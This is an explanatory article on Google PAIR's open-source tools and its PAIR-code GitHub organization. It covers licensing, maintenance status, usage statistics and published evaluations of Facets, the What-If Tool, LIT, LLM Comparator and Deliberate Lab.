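# Google PAIR's open-source releases and the PAIR-code GitHub organization

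## What PAIR set out to do and how its GitHub organization works

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a group at Google that studies how people understand and use machine learning, AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Its founders, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, were senior staff research scientists on the Google Brain team when they announced it on 10 July 2017. The group publishes research papers, teaching material and software. It puts much of the software in PAIR-code, a shared account on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

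### Aims and audiences

The founding announcement, *PAIR* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017), divided the group's research by the people it should help. Engineers and researchers needed better tools and teaching material for building and understanding machine learning systems. Domain experts, such as doctors, farmers and musicians, might use AI to support their work. For "everyday users", the founders asked how machine learning could be inclusive and whether they could "democratize the technology behind AI".

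The announcement did not define "democratize", which could mean that more people use AI, understand it, or can build and change it. Releasing source code helps most directly with building and changing, and mostly for people who can already program. The announcement promised open-source tools "for researchers and other experts to use". Although it put the question about democratizing AI under everyday users, the two tools PAIR released that day, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, were for engineers who needed to inspect their training data. Other parts of the plan were broader, including educational materials and work on education and science with two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT.

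By May 2023 PAIR had new leaders and was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team within Google Research, according to *Responsible AI at Google Research*, a post by PAIR's co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023). They described the continuing aim as making AI "more understandable, interpretable, fun, and usable by more people around the world". The phrase "usable by more people" partly overlaps in meaning with "democratize", a word their post does not use.

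### What the account holds

On GitHub, a repository holds one project's files and their history, and an organization is a shared account. Google runs many organizations, usually one per product area or project, and each may set its own policies, according to Google's *GitHub Organizations* page. PAIR-code is a small one. Google's *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world* (2026) reports that the company has created more than 15,000 public GitHub repositories in 15 years and still maintains more than 5,000. Those figures suggest that roughly two thirds are no longer maintained, so it would not be unusual for a PAIR project to become inactive.

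PAIR's GitHub account had 41 public repositories on 12 June 2024 and 42 a year later. The total reached 44 by 2 December 2025, when PAIR was adding tools for language models, and 45 by 1 August 2026. These totals include projects that PAIR has stopped maintaining and exclude any repositories it has deleted or moved out of the account.

GitHub does not sort the repositories by purpose, but their descriptions suggest four rough kinds:

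- **Analysis tools** help a user inspect data or probe a trained model. The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) and the What-If Tool belong here.
- **Visualization libraries** are components for other programmers. One is umap-js, a JavaScript version of UMAP, a method that reduces data with many dimensions to two or three so that a person can plot it. Another, scatter-gl, draws interactive scatter plots in a browser.
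- **Teaching material** includes the code behind PAIR's interactive essays, the AI Explorables, and code that accompanies a podcast called *Tic-Tac-Toe the Hard Way*.
- **Research prototypes** make up a long and varied tail. Wordcraft is a text editor with AI features for writing short stories. Deliberate Lab runs online experiments on how groups of people and language models behave together.

The prototypes become dated quickly. In 2020 PAIR listed Cam Scroller, a browser extension for scrolling web pages by gesturing at a webcam. By March 2026 it had AutoNotes, for taking notes with AI, and Lumi, for reading research papers with AI.

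Attention falls very unevenly across the account. GitHub shows two counts beside each repository: stars, which are users' bookmarks, and forks, which are users' own copies of the code. On 1 August 2026 the six repositories that GitHub displayed as PAIR's most popular had these figures:

| Repository | Purpose | Stars | Forks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| facets | Visualizing datasets | 7,300 | 885 | Archived |
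| lit | Analyzing models | 3,700 | 371 | Open |
| what-if-tool | Probing trained models | 1,000 | 184 | Open |
| saliency | Explaining image models | 997 | 192 | Open |
| llm-comparator | Comparing language model responses | 527 | 57 | Archived |
| umap-js | Reducing data for plotting | 432 | 39 | Open |

Facets alone has about half the stars in the table. At the other end, a prototype called waterfall-of-meaning had five stars in June 2025.

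Some of PAIR's best-known work is outside PAIR-code, so any total of the organization's stars or repositories undercounts what the group has released. PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* page describes 20 tools, including TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that a visitor can adjust and train in a browser, and the Embedding Projector, which plots high-dimensional data. The code for both is in the GitHub account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Their addresses are on Google's page for the *Big Picture Group*, a separate visualization group that later became part of PAIR. The Embedding Projector has no repository of its own because it is a component of TensorBoard, TensorFlow's visualization program. PAIR also lists TCAV, whose code is outside PAIR-code too. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that people recognize, such as stripes, affects a model's decision. A user supplies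 examples of the concept, and the software finds the direction in the model's internal values that separates them from other examples, then tests how the output responds to movement in that direction.

### What the licence permits

Nearly all the code in the account carries the Apache License 2.0, a standard licence from January 2004. Its full text, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), lets anyone copy, change and distribute the code anywhere in the world without paying. PAIR cannot revoke these rights from people who comply with the terms, even if it stops work on a tool.

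Anyone who passes the code on must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the original comes with a NOTICE file, they must also include its attributions in the new version. They do not have to publish their own changes, and they may license those changes under different terms. A company can therefore build a PAIR tool into a closed commercial product.

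Each contributor also licenses to users any of their patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, alleging that the software infringes a patent, loses their patent licence for that software on the day they file. The licence allows the use of Google's names and trademarks only to describe where the code came from. It also excludes any warranty and, as far as the law allows, any liability for damage, so a hospital or bank that adopts a tool bears the risk itself.

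PAIR probably chose these terms to follow Google policy rather than to promote democratization. Google's *Preparing For Release* requires staff to use the Apache License unless they have a specific reason to use another, such as an intended audience that has standardized on a different license. Google says it favors Apache because it gives the company "the best legal protections" and gives others wide freedom.

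GitHub prints a licence label beside a repository when it recognizes the licence file. The main list on PAIR's organization page showed 20 different repositories across three dates between June 2025 and March 2026, and 19 of them had the label Apache-2.0. The exception was depth-maps-art-and-illusions, which explores how a depth-prediction model interprets artworks and had no label when PAIR listed it in June 2025. A repository without a label may still be licensed, because the terms can appear inside its source files. But copyright applies to software automatically, so someone who finds no licence there either should not assume they may reuse the code.

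### The disclaimer and the contributor agreement

The introductory files, or READMEs, for PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* and *Saliency Library* both include the sentence "This is not an official Google product" near the end, even though Google employees wrote the tools and Google's rules call for a Google copyright notice in the source files. The sentence looks like company boilerplate. In April 2018, Frias (2018), in *Updated README.md file*, added a near-identical line to an unrelated Google project between markers that read "Google Required Disclaimer".

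Google releases official products with dedicated teams, as well as "20% side projects" that employees work on for part of their working time. The support for PAIR's tools falls somewhere between the two. PAIR describes LIT as a research project that a small team is actively developing, and asks users for suggestions and bug reports. Users can expect some attention from that team but have no product contract to rely on.

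Google also requires outside contributors to sign a Contributor License Agreement before a maintainer can accept their pull requests, which are proposed changes to PAIR's own copy of the code. Contributors keep ownership of their work and give Google permission to use and distribute it. One signature covers all Google projects. Individuals sign through a web form, which requires a Google account and takes effect at once. If an employer owns the work, someone with authority to sign for the company must approve a corporate version and then name the employees who may contribute.

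The Apache License already places contributions under its own terms by default. Google also requires a contributor license agreement because contributors may not have the right to give their code away. A programmer's employer often owns what the programmer writes. In *Alphabet CLA Policy and Rationale*, Google's open-source office describes a case in which an engineer signs without authority, the employer objects, and the recipient has to find and remove everything the engineer sent. Signers must state that the work is original and that they may license it. The agreement imposes nothing on people who only download, use or fork a tool.

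Google's *Accepting Contributions* page encourages project teams to accept outside patches and to keep the process easy enough for at least 20 times the initial number of contributors. PAIR's projects have drawn fairly few contributors. GitHub lists 38 for LIT and 13 for the saliency library, without separating Google staff from outsiders.

### What GitHub's figures can show

Stars and forks are only a rough measure of attention. A person can star a tool without ever running it, and a company can install it on hundreds of machines without this showing on GitHub. Both counts can also fall; the saliency library had 197 forks in December 2025 and 192 the following August. Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. Google cautions about its own contributor statistics that one person may have several accounts and that some accounts are bots.

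The GitHub pages for LIT and the saliency library both show "No packages published", but that line refers only to GitHub's own package service. PAIR distributes both tools through Python's public package index, and users can install them with pip, Python's standard installer. Download counts from that index would come closer to measuring use, though automated systems inflate them.

The "updated" date is more misleading, because readers naturally take it as a sign that a project is active. On 28 June 2025, nine of the ten repositories at the top of PAIR's list had the same date, 24 June. The nine included LIT, which was under active development, and deeplearnjs-legacy-loader, which PAIR's description labels "Deprecated". The latter had three stars, no open issues (users' reports of bugs or requests) and 20 open pull requests.

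The activity on nine projects in one day probably came from Dependabot, a GitHub service that opens a pull request when a package that a project needs has a newer or safer version. People are unlikely to have worked on all nine that day. Ecosyste.ms, an open index of software projects, has counted 29 Dependabot requests in Deliberate Lab, 26 in Lumi and 18 in a repository of PAIR's interpretability work. Such requests can refresh the date on a project that nobody has worked on for years. The commit history, which records the author and date of each accepted change, is a better guide to human activity if the reader ignores changes by bots.

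Archiving should be a clearer signal. According to GitHub's *Archiving repositories* page, an owner who archives a repository makes its code, issues and pull requests read-only and indicates that it is no longer actively maintained. Users can still star or fork the project. But the owner can unarchive it at any time, as PAIR did with one of its oldest repositories.

### The saliency library

PAIR's saliency repository dates from 9 June 2017, a month before the group's public announcement. It helps explain the output of image models. A saliency map shades each part of a picture according to how much it influenced the model's answer, which can show, for example, whether a classifier relied on the animal or on the grass behind it. The simplest method calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the model's score, but the resulting maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad, which PAIR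 developed, makes many noisy copies of the picture, 25 by default in this library, and combines their maps to cancel most of the speckle.

The library contains nine such techniques, three of them PAIR's own, and a metric for comparing the quality of maps without human judges. In 2020 PAIR described the library as a TensorFlow implementation. A later version works with any machine learning framework because the user writes a short function that passes images to the model and returns the values the chosen technique needs.

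Its maintenance record is less clear. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository was not archived on 22 May 2024, and its last code update was on 20 March. PAIR had archived it by 9 June 2025, when Ecosyste.ms still listed 20 March 2024 as the last code update. It was still archived on 28 June, but PAIR had unarchived it by 2 December 2025, and it remained so in August 2026.

PAIR does not explain either change in the README. On its *Repository management* page, Google instructs staff to state in the README that a project is no longer maintained before archiving it. The README copy that Ecosyste.ms stored with its record of the archived repository has no such statement. It includes the line "We are accepting pull requests to add new methods!", although GitHub's settings blocked pull requests at the time. The line is also in the reopened repository's README. Researchers can again submit new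 techniques, but PAIR has not publicly committed to reviewing them.

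## Facets and the What-If Tool: examining data and classifiers

PAIR's first widely noticed tools were for models that take a picture or a row of a table and return a category or a number. Facets, released in 2017, shows users what is in the data. The What-If Tool, released in 2018, lets users test the trained model and includes both Facets displays.

### What Facets shows

Machine learning datasets often come as tables in which each row is one example, such as a person, and each column is a feature, such as age. Facets Overview summarizes each feature by charting the spread of its values and counting missing values and zeros, and it colors suspicious figures red. It can also put two datasets on one chart, usually the training data a model learns from and the test data developers hold back to check it.

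In *Facets*, Wexler (2017) ran Overview on UCI Census, a public dataset that researchers use to practise predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The chart showed that the income label "<=50K" in the training file appeared as "<=50K." in the test file, with an added full stop. A reader could easily miss the difference, but software treats the two labels as separate categories, so a test would mark correct predictions as wrong.

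Facets Dive shows each data point as a dot or a small picture, and the user chooses which features set its position and color. Wexler used it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, with the human label setting the row and the model's prediction setting the column. The model had classified one picture labeled "cat" as a frog, and the picture did show a frog. An accuracy score alone would have counted this labeling mistake as the model's error.

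Both displays run in a web browser. PAIR's demo site let people load their own data without installing anything or sending the data to a server, so Facets was easier to start using than most of PAIR's later tools. Users still needed a dataset and some idea of what a fault in the data looks like.

### How Facets ended

Facets is the most starred project in PAIR-code, but PAIR no longer develops it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code was last updated on 24 May 2023, and PAIR had archived the repository by October 2024 with 82 issues open. By then 33 people had contributed 181 changes. PAIR does not mention in the README that work has stopped or explain why it archived the repository.

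One likely factor is that Facets relied on HTML Imports, a way for one web page to load parts of another. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 70* describes the feature as part of an early experiment that other browsers had not implemented, and the Facets README lists "work only in Chrome" as a known issue. Chrome 80 removed HTML Imports in February 2020, according to Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 80*. From then on, Facets needed a polyfill, a script that imitates a missing browser feature.

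The polyfill worked for some people and not for others. Many users ran Facets in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its output. In the GitHub report *HTML Imports is deprecated error still here!*, one user said the display broke whenever they ran the same cell twice, and another wrote that Facets no longer worked in any Google Cloud notebook. A fresh installation worked for Wexler, who suspected that a particular notebook environment was causing the problem. A developer answering a related GitHub report, *Binning*, also suspected "some combination of the WebComponents Polyfill and the notebook environment". The user in that report had to restart Jupyter each time.

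PAIR could have replaced the old code. The What-If Tool's release notes show that its team stopped using HTML Imports in the notebook version before Chrome 80 came out, but Facets never got an equivalent fix. However, PAIR kept changing Facets for three years after Chrome 80, so the browser change cannot be the whole explanation. A shortage of staff time or a shift of interest to newer tools would also fit the dates.

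The code remains useful in other products. Google Cloud's *Inspecting a Dataset for Bias using TensorFlow Data Validation and Facets Overview* is a two-hour lab that teaches Overview alongside TensorFlow Data Validation, another Google tool for checking data.

### Know Your Data

PAIR-code also has an archived repository for a later dataset tool, Know Your Data, which Google introduced in 2021. The tool counts how often two properties of an image occur together and compares that count with chance. In *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, Díaz and Denton (2021) applied it to COCO Captions, a collection of more than 300,000 images with five human-written captions each. The word "attractive" appeared with "male", "man" or "boy" 12 times, when chance would predict about 60. It appeared with the equivalent female words 2.62 times as often as expected by chance.

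Such counts need to be checked against the images. Díaz and Denton looked for older people in active scenes by opening the images whose captions contained both "old" and "running". None of these images showed older people, and several showed locomotives.

According to Ecosyste.ms, the PAIR-code repository for Know Your Data held only the code for the tool's website and user documentation, under the Apache License. Outsiders could not use it to continue the tool themselves. They depended on a version that Google hosted, which at first supported only a small set of image datasets. The last code update came in October 2022.

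### Editing an example and finding its nearest counterfactual

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced the tool on 11 September 2018 as a new feature of TensorBoard. The tool treats a model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading the outputs without looking at the calculations inside. It therefore works with many kinds of model, but it can only show how a model behaves, not which internal steps produce that behavior.

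The simplest operation is to pick one example, change a value and run the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on 500 people from the census test data. For one of them, a linear classifier predicted a high income, but a neural network gave that outcome a score of 0.336, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. When the user raised the person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 and changed nothing else, the network's score rose to 0.991 and the two models agreed.

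The tool can also search the dataset for the most similar example that the model classifies differently. Wexler and colleagues call this a counterfactual, though they note that researchers on causation use the word in another sense. "Most similar" needs a definition, and the tool adds up a distance for every feature:

- For a number, it takes the difference between the two values and divides by that feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, two people 20 years apart are 2 units apart.
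- For a category, the distance is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two examples drawn from the dataset would share a value for that feature.

Under the rule for categories, features with many possible values count for very little. A mismatch adds 0.5 for a feature with two equally common values, but only 0.01 for one with 100. By default the tool adds the distances together (the L1 norm). Users can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), which gives large single differences more weight. Notebook users can also write their own distance rule, according to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *What-If Tool*.

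For the person with the $3,411 gain, the nearest counterfactual was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This looks inconsistent with the first test, in which a larger gain raised the score. A partial dependence plot, which recalculates the prediction while one feature moves through a range of values, explained the difference. About 90% of the people had no capital gain. The network had learned to treat a small gain as a sign of low income, a large gain as a sign of high income, and zero as weak evidence of either. In the linear model, a larger gain always moved the score in the same direction.

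The plot shows that more capital gain does not always help, which a developer who had tried only the first edit might have missed. This finding is about the network and does not mean that people would earn more if they gave up a small investment.

### Setting fairness thresholds

Many classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns it into a decision. A lender might approve every applicant who scores above 0.5. The What-If Tool lets users move the threshold for the whole dataset or for each group separately and see how the error rates change. Users can also set a cost ratio, which is how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A cancer screening program, for example, might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. At the default ratio of 1, the tool picks the threshold with the highest accuracy.

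It can then choose thresholds automatically under five strategies:

| Strategy | What the tool aims for |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One cut-off for everyone, based on the cost ratio |
| Group thresholds | The best cut-off for each group, based on the cost ratio |
| Demographic parity | A similar share of positive predictions in each group |
| Equal opportunity | A similar share of correct predictions among each group's positive predictions |
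| Equal accuracy | A similar share of correct predictions in each group |

The entry for equal opportunity follows the paper's wording, which differs from the usual definition. Researchers normally use the term when a model correctly identifies a similar share of actual positives, such as borrowers who would repay, in each group. A user who reports a result under this heading should state which definition they mean.

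On the census data, the neural network and the linear classifier both predicted high incomes for men far more often than for women, and the true labels showed the same pattern. To reach demographic parity, the tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women. This required no retraining, but a deployed system with separate thresholds needs each person's sex to classify them. Wexler and colleagues also warn that parity can disadvantage groups whose true positives the model misses more often. The tool calculates the consequences of each choice so that the user can decide.

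### What the 2019 paper found

Wexler and colleagues developed the What-If Tool over 15 months of studies. They recruited four teams and eight individuals at their company who were building TensorFlow models. These participants set up an early version with their own data, talked aloud while exploring it, and then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks before an interview. After the public release, the researchers held a workshop with five machine learning novices who brought their own data. More than 70 people attended another workshop, held at Harvard.

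The team changed the design in response to user feedback, and made one feature less interactive. Moving a threshold originally rearranged all the data points on screen at once. Users found this confusing and slow, so the team replaced the moving points with tables and curves of the error rates.

The best evidence that the tool works comes from two bugs found with it at "a large technology company", probably Google. A researcher loaded 2,000 examples into the tool to study a model already in use. The partial dependence plot for one feature, which they expected to matter, was flat for every example they looked at. A fault in the code that supplied data to the live model had kept the feature from reaching it. Wexler's 2018 launch post describes a Google team finding what sounds like the same bug, so the two accounts probably should not count as separate successes.

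The other bug was in a model that predicted a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. A software engineer compared two versions and saw that the older one almost always predicted higher values. The older version's data code had swapped the first and last measurements, so it was predicting the earlier measurement from the later one. Standard tests had missed this because the same code prepared the training and test data, so the error rates looked reasonable.

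These cases are persuasive because both faults were real and the teams' usual checks had missed them. They do not show how often the tool finds faults, since the paper describes selected successes and does not compare the tool's users with engineers using other methods.

In a third case, MIT students examined stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They trained a linear model on police records of more than 150,000 encounters between 2011 and 2015 to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person. Its inputs included age, race, gender, criminal record, location and the officer involved. As the students expected, race, gender and age mattered. But the nearest-counterfactual search often returned a record that was the same except for the officer and the time, and the students concluded that the officer mattered most.

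The distance rule may have exaggerated this result. If the tool treated officers as a category and the data included many of them, changing the officer would have added almost nothing to the distance, so the search would have favored matches with a different officer. The students had also looked closely at cases near the 0.5 threshold, where a small change can flip the prediction. The search shows that changing the officer could change the model's decision, but the students would have needed a measure independent of the distance rule to rank the officer above race or age.

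They also used the fairness tab and reported that, in their model, Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one, while white people had the greatest advantage. These results describe a model of the police records, and a model can miss patterns or add its own errors.

### Who could use it

The Boston project is close to what PAIR originally wanted. Wexler and colleagues write that they first had "data journalists, activists, and civil society groups" in mind. Testing showed that many of these people couldn't use the tool because it required a trained model and a dataset. The team then narrowed its audience to people with some machine learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. Even the Boston users, who did their project for an information policy course, were engineering and computer science undergraduates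 who could train a classifier.

PAIR's README still listed "non-technical stakeholders" and "lay users" among the intended audience and described the tool as needing "absolutely no code". The tool needs no code once it is running, but a TensorBoard user first has to run the model on a TensorFlow server and convert the data to a TensorFlow file format, according to TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*. Lay users could try PAIR's ready-made web demos or load a spreadsheet file that already contained a model's predictions. With a spreadsheet, they could not use the tool's main attraction, which is editing an example and seeing the prediction change.

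Outside researchers have also criticized fairness tools as too limited for experts. In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) note that an organization may have dozens of candidate models, each with a different balance of accuracy and fairness. They discuss the What-If Tool among existing tools, which they argue do not let people compare a large set at once. The criticism is fair, since the What-If Tool compares two models at most. But Kitharidis and colleagues were proposing their own alternative, which groups models by the features they rely on, and they tested it on datasets rather than with practitioners. Their work identifies a missing function but provides little evidence about whether organizations that use the What-If Tool make better decisions. The bugs described in the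 2019 paper don't answer that question either, because finding a coding error is a different task from choosing a fair model.

### From TensorBoard to a separate package

At launch, the What-If Tool's code was part of TensorBoard, which put it in front of people who were already training models. This was awkward for the developers, and in December 2019 they moved the code to its own repository in PAIR-code. Wexler (2019), in *What-If Tool code moved to its own repo (out of TensorBoard)*, explained that the move would make the code easier for outsiders to find and contribute to, and that the team could now control its own releases.

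Version 1.6 completed the separation. Google Groups dates James Wexler's announcement of it to 18 February 2020. The tool became a package called tensorboard-plugin-wit, and TensorBoard listed it as a dependency, so the installer would add it automatically and most users would notice no difference. However, certain combinations of the two packages stopped TensorBoard from starting, and a change to its troubleshooting script, *diagnose*, added a warning about them.

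The dependency makes the download figures hard to interpret. pypilb's May 2026 listing, *tensorboard-plugin-wit*, shows 2,394,192 downloads in 30 days. Anyone who installed a version of TensorBoard that required the plugin got it too, even if they never opened the What-If Tool. Automated systems add to the count, since a company's test server may reinstall the same packages every time a programmer changes code. The count also leaves out anyone who used only the web demos, which required no download.

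By 2026, even new TensorBoard installations could not explain the total, because TensorBoard no longer required the plugin. The package information for version 2.11.2, from January 2023, still listed it as a requirement, but the information for version 2.16.2, from February 2024, did not. Version 2.20.0 was the newest in May 2026, according to Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow*, and DepScope's *tensorboard* does not include the plugin among the ten dependencies it lists. Much of the remaining traffic probably comes from projects that keep installing older versions of TensorBoard. The plugin's page, PyPI's *What-If Tool TensorBoard plugin*, still states that TensorBoard depends on it.

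The last release of the What-If Tool was version 1.8.1, on 12 October 2021. RepositoryStats counted six changes to the main code between January 2022 and February 2025, with 70 issues and 21 pull requests open. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code/what-if-tool committers* lists no changes in the year to July 2025. The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13, from May 2023, call the plugin "unsupported" and direct users to LIT, PAIR's later and broader tool, to avoid errors from incompatible versions of a shared data library.

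By August 2026, PAIR had archived Facets but not the What-If Tool, although neither was getting new releases. TensorFlow's website still has the guide to opening the What-If Tool in TensorBoard, and the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI still has a *What-if tool* page. A newcomer who follows the guide with a current version of TensorBoard will not find the plugin installed.

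## LIT, LLM Comparator and later tools for language models

The What-If Tool suited models that read a row of a table and return a score. Language models take in text of any length and may return a label, a set of links between words or a whole paragraph. In 2020 PAIR and Google's Language team released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) for examining these models. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team wanted one browser interface in which a developer could find where a model performs badly, look for the reason behind a prediction, and change the input to see what happens. Separate tools already did each of these jobs, but switching between them or adapting research code could take days.

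### Connecting a model and a dataset

To use LIT on a new model, a developer writes a short Python script. One part loads the examples, and another, called a wrapper, sends examples to the model and returns its predictions. The script then passes both parts to LIT's server, and the developer opens the interface in a browser. The model can use TensorFlow, PyTorch or anything else that runs from Python, and it can run on a remote server.

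The dataset and the wrapper each include a "spec", which lists their fields and gives each field a type. Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Spec | Fields and types |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Premise (text), hypothesis (text), label (one of a fixed set of categories) |
| Model input | Premise (text), hypothesis (text) |
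| Model output | Probabilities for each category, with a pointer to "label" as the correct answer |

LIT uses these types to choose its displays. The component that calculates accuracy looks for a field of category probabilities, follows the pointer to the correct answers and compares the two. LIT shows a map of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, only if the model returns them. A model that returns only a label still works, but with fewer displays.

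The spec also makes outside extensions practical. A programmer can write a new chart that looks for a certain type of field, and the chart will work with every model that has one. They can also define a new type, such as one for the names a model has found in a text, and add a component to display it.

Because of this flexibility, LIT has little built in that is specific to any one model's internals, so techniques that manipulate those internals need more code than they would in a tool for a single library.

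### Three analyses with LIT

Tenney and colleagues used LIT to look for gender bias in a model for identifying whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on sentences from Winogender, a dataset in which each sentence has a pronoun and two people it could mean, such as a technician and a customer. They selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and the occupation is one where women hold fewer than 25% of US jobs. The model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

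The second selection matters because averaging over all the sentences could hide much of the bias. A model that tends not to link "she" with "technician" will make mistakes when the technician is the right answer, but the same tendency helps when the right answer is the customer. The figures describe one model on one dataset, and LIT doesn't show the developer how to correct the bias.

The researchers also tested whether a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative handles "not" correctly. It correctly classified all 56 reviews containing the word. They then edited one of these reviews, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." When they removed "not", the model's prediction became strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. Both predictions are sensible, but edits to a single sentence are only a spot check.

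The third analysis is less convincing. A model summarizing a news story wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 most similar examples from the training data, in which "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase. But a search for similar text would probably return many uses of "captain" whether or not those examples caused the error. Retraining the model without them would be a better test.

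In 2020, LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once, far fewer than tools that calculate statistics without an interactive display. It was also of little use for monitoring a model during training.

### LIT's releases and use

PAIR widened LIT's scope over the next four years. The table combines the change notes in PAIR's *Releases* with dates from its mailing list, *lit-annoucements*, and SourceForge (2024), a software download site.

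| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | April 2021 | Works inside notebooks |
| 0.4 | November 2021 | Early support for tables and images |
| 0.5 | December 2022 | New name, Learning Interpretability Tool; up to 100,000 examples |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | New layout; users can load models and datasets from the interface |
| 1.3 | October 2024 | Prompt debugging on Google Cloud |
| 1.3.1 | December 2024 | Latest release |

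Version 0.4 of LIT added several What-If Tool features, including partial dependence plots and separate fairness thresholds for different groups. Version 0.5 added a data display based on Facets Dive. These additions let LIT do much of what the two older tools did, which may help explain why PAIR stopped developing them.

LIT version 1.1 added prompt debugging. A user enters a prompt, and LIT highlights the parts of the preceding text that most influenced the model's answer. It can highlight single words, sentences or paragraphs, so a developer can see, for example, whether the model relied on an instruction or on one of the examples in the prompt. Version 1.1.1 extended this to more models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and models from Mistral.

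Development then slowed. Version 1.3.1 remained the newest on 18 November 2026, although PAIR still described LIT as under active development. On 4 March 2026, PAIR's GitHub page listed 52 open issues and 83 open pull requests for the repository. Some of the pull requests may be automatic updates from Dependabot.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 6,641 downloads of LIT's Python package, *lit-nlp*, in the month before 1 December 2026. The What-If Tool's plugin had far more, but LIT's figure is probably a better guide to deliberate use, because Ecosyste.ms found only two packages that depend on LIT.

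It is hard to tell how much of LIT was written by people outside Google. In its release notes, PAIR thanked 11 new contributors in 2022 and five in 2023 without naming their employers. At least three of them, Crystal Qian, Minsuk Kahng and Nada Hussein, were later listed as Google staff on papers about other PAIR tools. The README also mentions contributors from Google Summer of Code, a program in which Google pays newcomers to work on open-source projects, so neither the release notes nor GitHub's contributor total shows how many contributors were independent volunteers.

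### LLM Comparator

LLM Comparator helps developers of large language models (LLMs) examine another model's judgments about whether a new version is better than the old one, which they often need to know. Many developers use a model as the judge because long written answers rarely have one correct form, and paying people to compare thousands of them is expensive.

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process at Google. The judge receives a prompt and two answers, chooses a rating such as "A is much better" or "B is slightly better", and writes a short reason. Software converts the ratings to scores between 1.5 and -1.5. Ratings can depend on the order of the answers and can vary between runs, so developers repeat each comparison and average the scores. A fuller paper, also titled *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024), gives an example with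 six ratings for each prompt, half of them with the answers swapped. Model A wins if the average score is above 0.25, model B wins if it is below -0.25, and anything between is a tie.

Developers can't tell from a 54% win rate alone what has improved, so LLM Comparator splits the results by type of prompt, such as coding or poetry, and groups the judge's reasons into themes such as "is more concise". Users can also search the answers for features that might explain a preference, such as bulleted lists or the phrase "I'm sorry".

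The themes are imperfect because a language model also writes their labels. In tests on ten pairs of models, the tool matched reasons to themes more accurately than two standard clustering methods, with a score of 0.63 out of 1 against 0.43 and 0.19. However, its ten themes covered only 43% of the reasons, about the same as the other methods, so a developer who read only the themes could miss more than half of what the judge wrote. Even a complete summary would describe the judge's stated reasons, which may not be what determined its ratings.

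All the published usage figures cover use inside Google before the public release. In the first three months, more than 400 people used the tool to analyze over 1,000 experiments. After five months it had more than 1,000 users and 2,500 experiments, and over 100 people had opened at least ten experiments each.

The researchers also watched six Google employees analyze their own recent evaluations. One read the answers where their model had scored worst, partly to check whether the judge was right. Another hid the scores and tried to predict them. In a later survey of 26 repeat users, 22 were satisfied with reading individual answers in the tool, but only 12 were satisfied with its search for patterns. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it before the survey. Neither study measured whether the tool led to better models.

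Google announced the public release of LLM Comparator on 14 May 2024 in a post mainly about new Gemma models, *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024). Outsiders got the core features and a Python package that prepares the data, but not the internal systems that run an evaluation and give Google's developers a link to the results in the tool. One employee credited this integration for colleagues' frequent use of the tool, so the internal figures probably overstate how readily outsiders would adopt the public version.

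PAIR archived the repository on 12 February 2026, 21 months after the release. PAIR's *LLM Comparator* page gives no reason, and the README still describes the project as under active development. In June 2026 Google's *LLM Comparator* documentation still presented the tool to developers without mentioning the archiving.

*Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Visa Research, discusses LLM Comparator as earlier work on comparing language models. The researchers built their own system because existing tools did not compare how models write code. The citation does not show that Visa used LLM Comparator.

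### Deliberate Lab

By 2024 the PAIR researchers behind LLM Comparator had moved from Google Research to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Their largest newer project, Deliberate Lab, is for studying how people behave in groups, with or without language models. Its users are often psychologists or economists, whereas LIT's are typically developers with a model to test.

Researchers can use Deliberate Lab to build group experiments without writing code, by combining ready-made stages such as a chat, a survey or an election. Older software for group experiments requires programming, and survey websites usually handle one participant at a time. Language models can join the experiments as participants or as mediators that guide the discussion.

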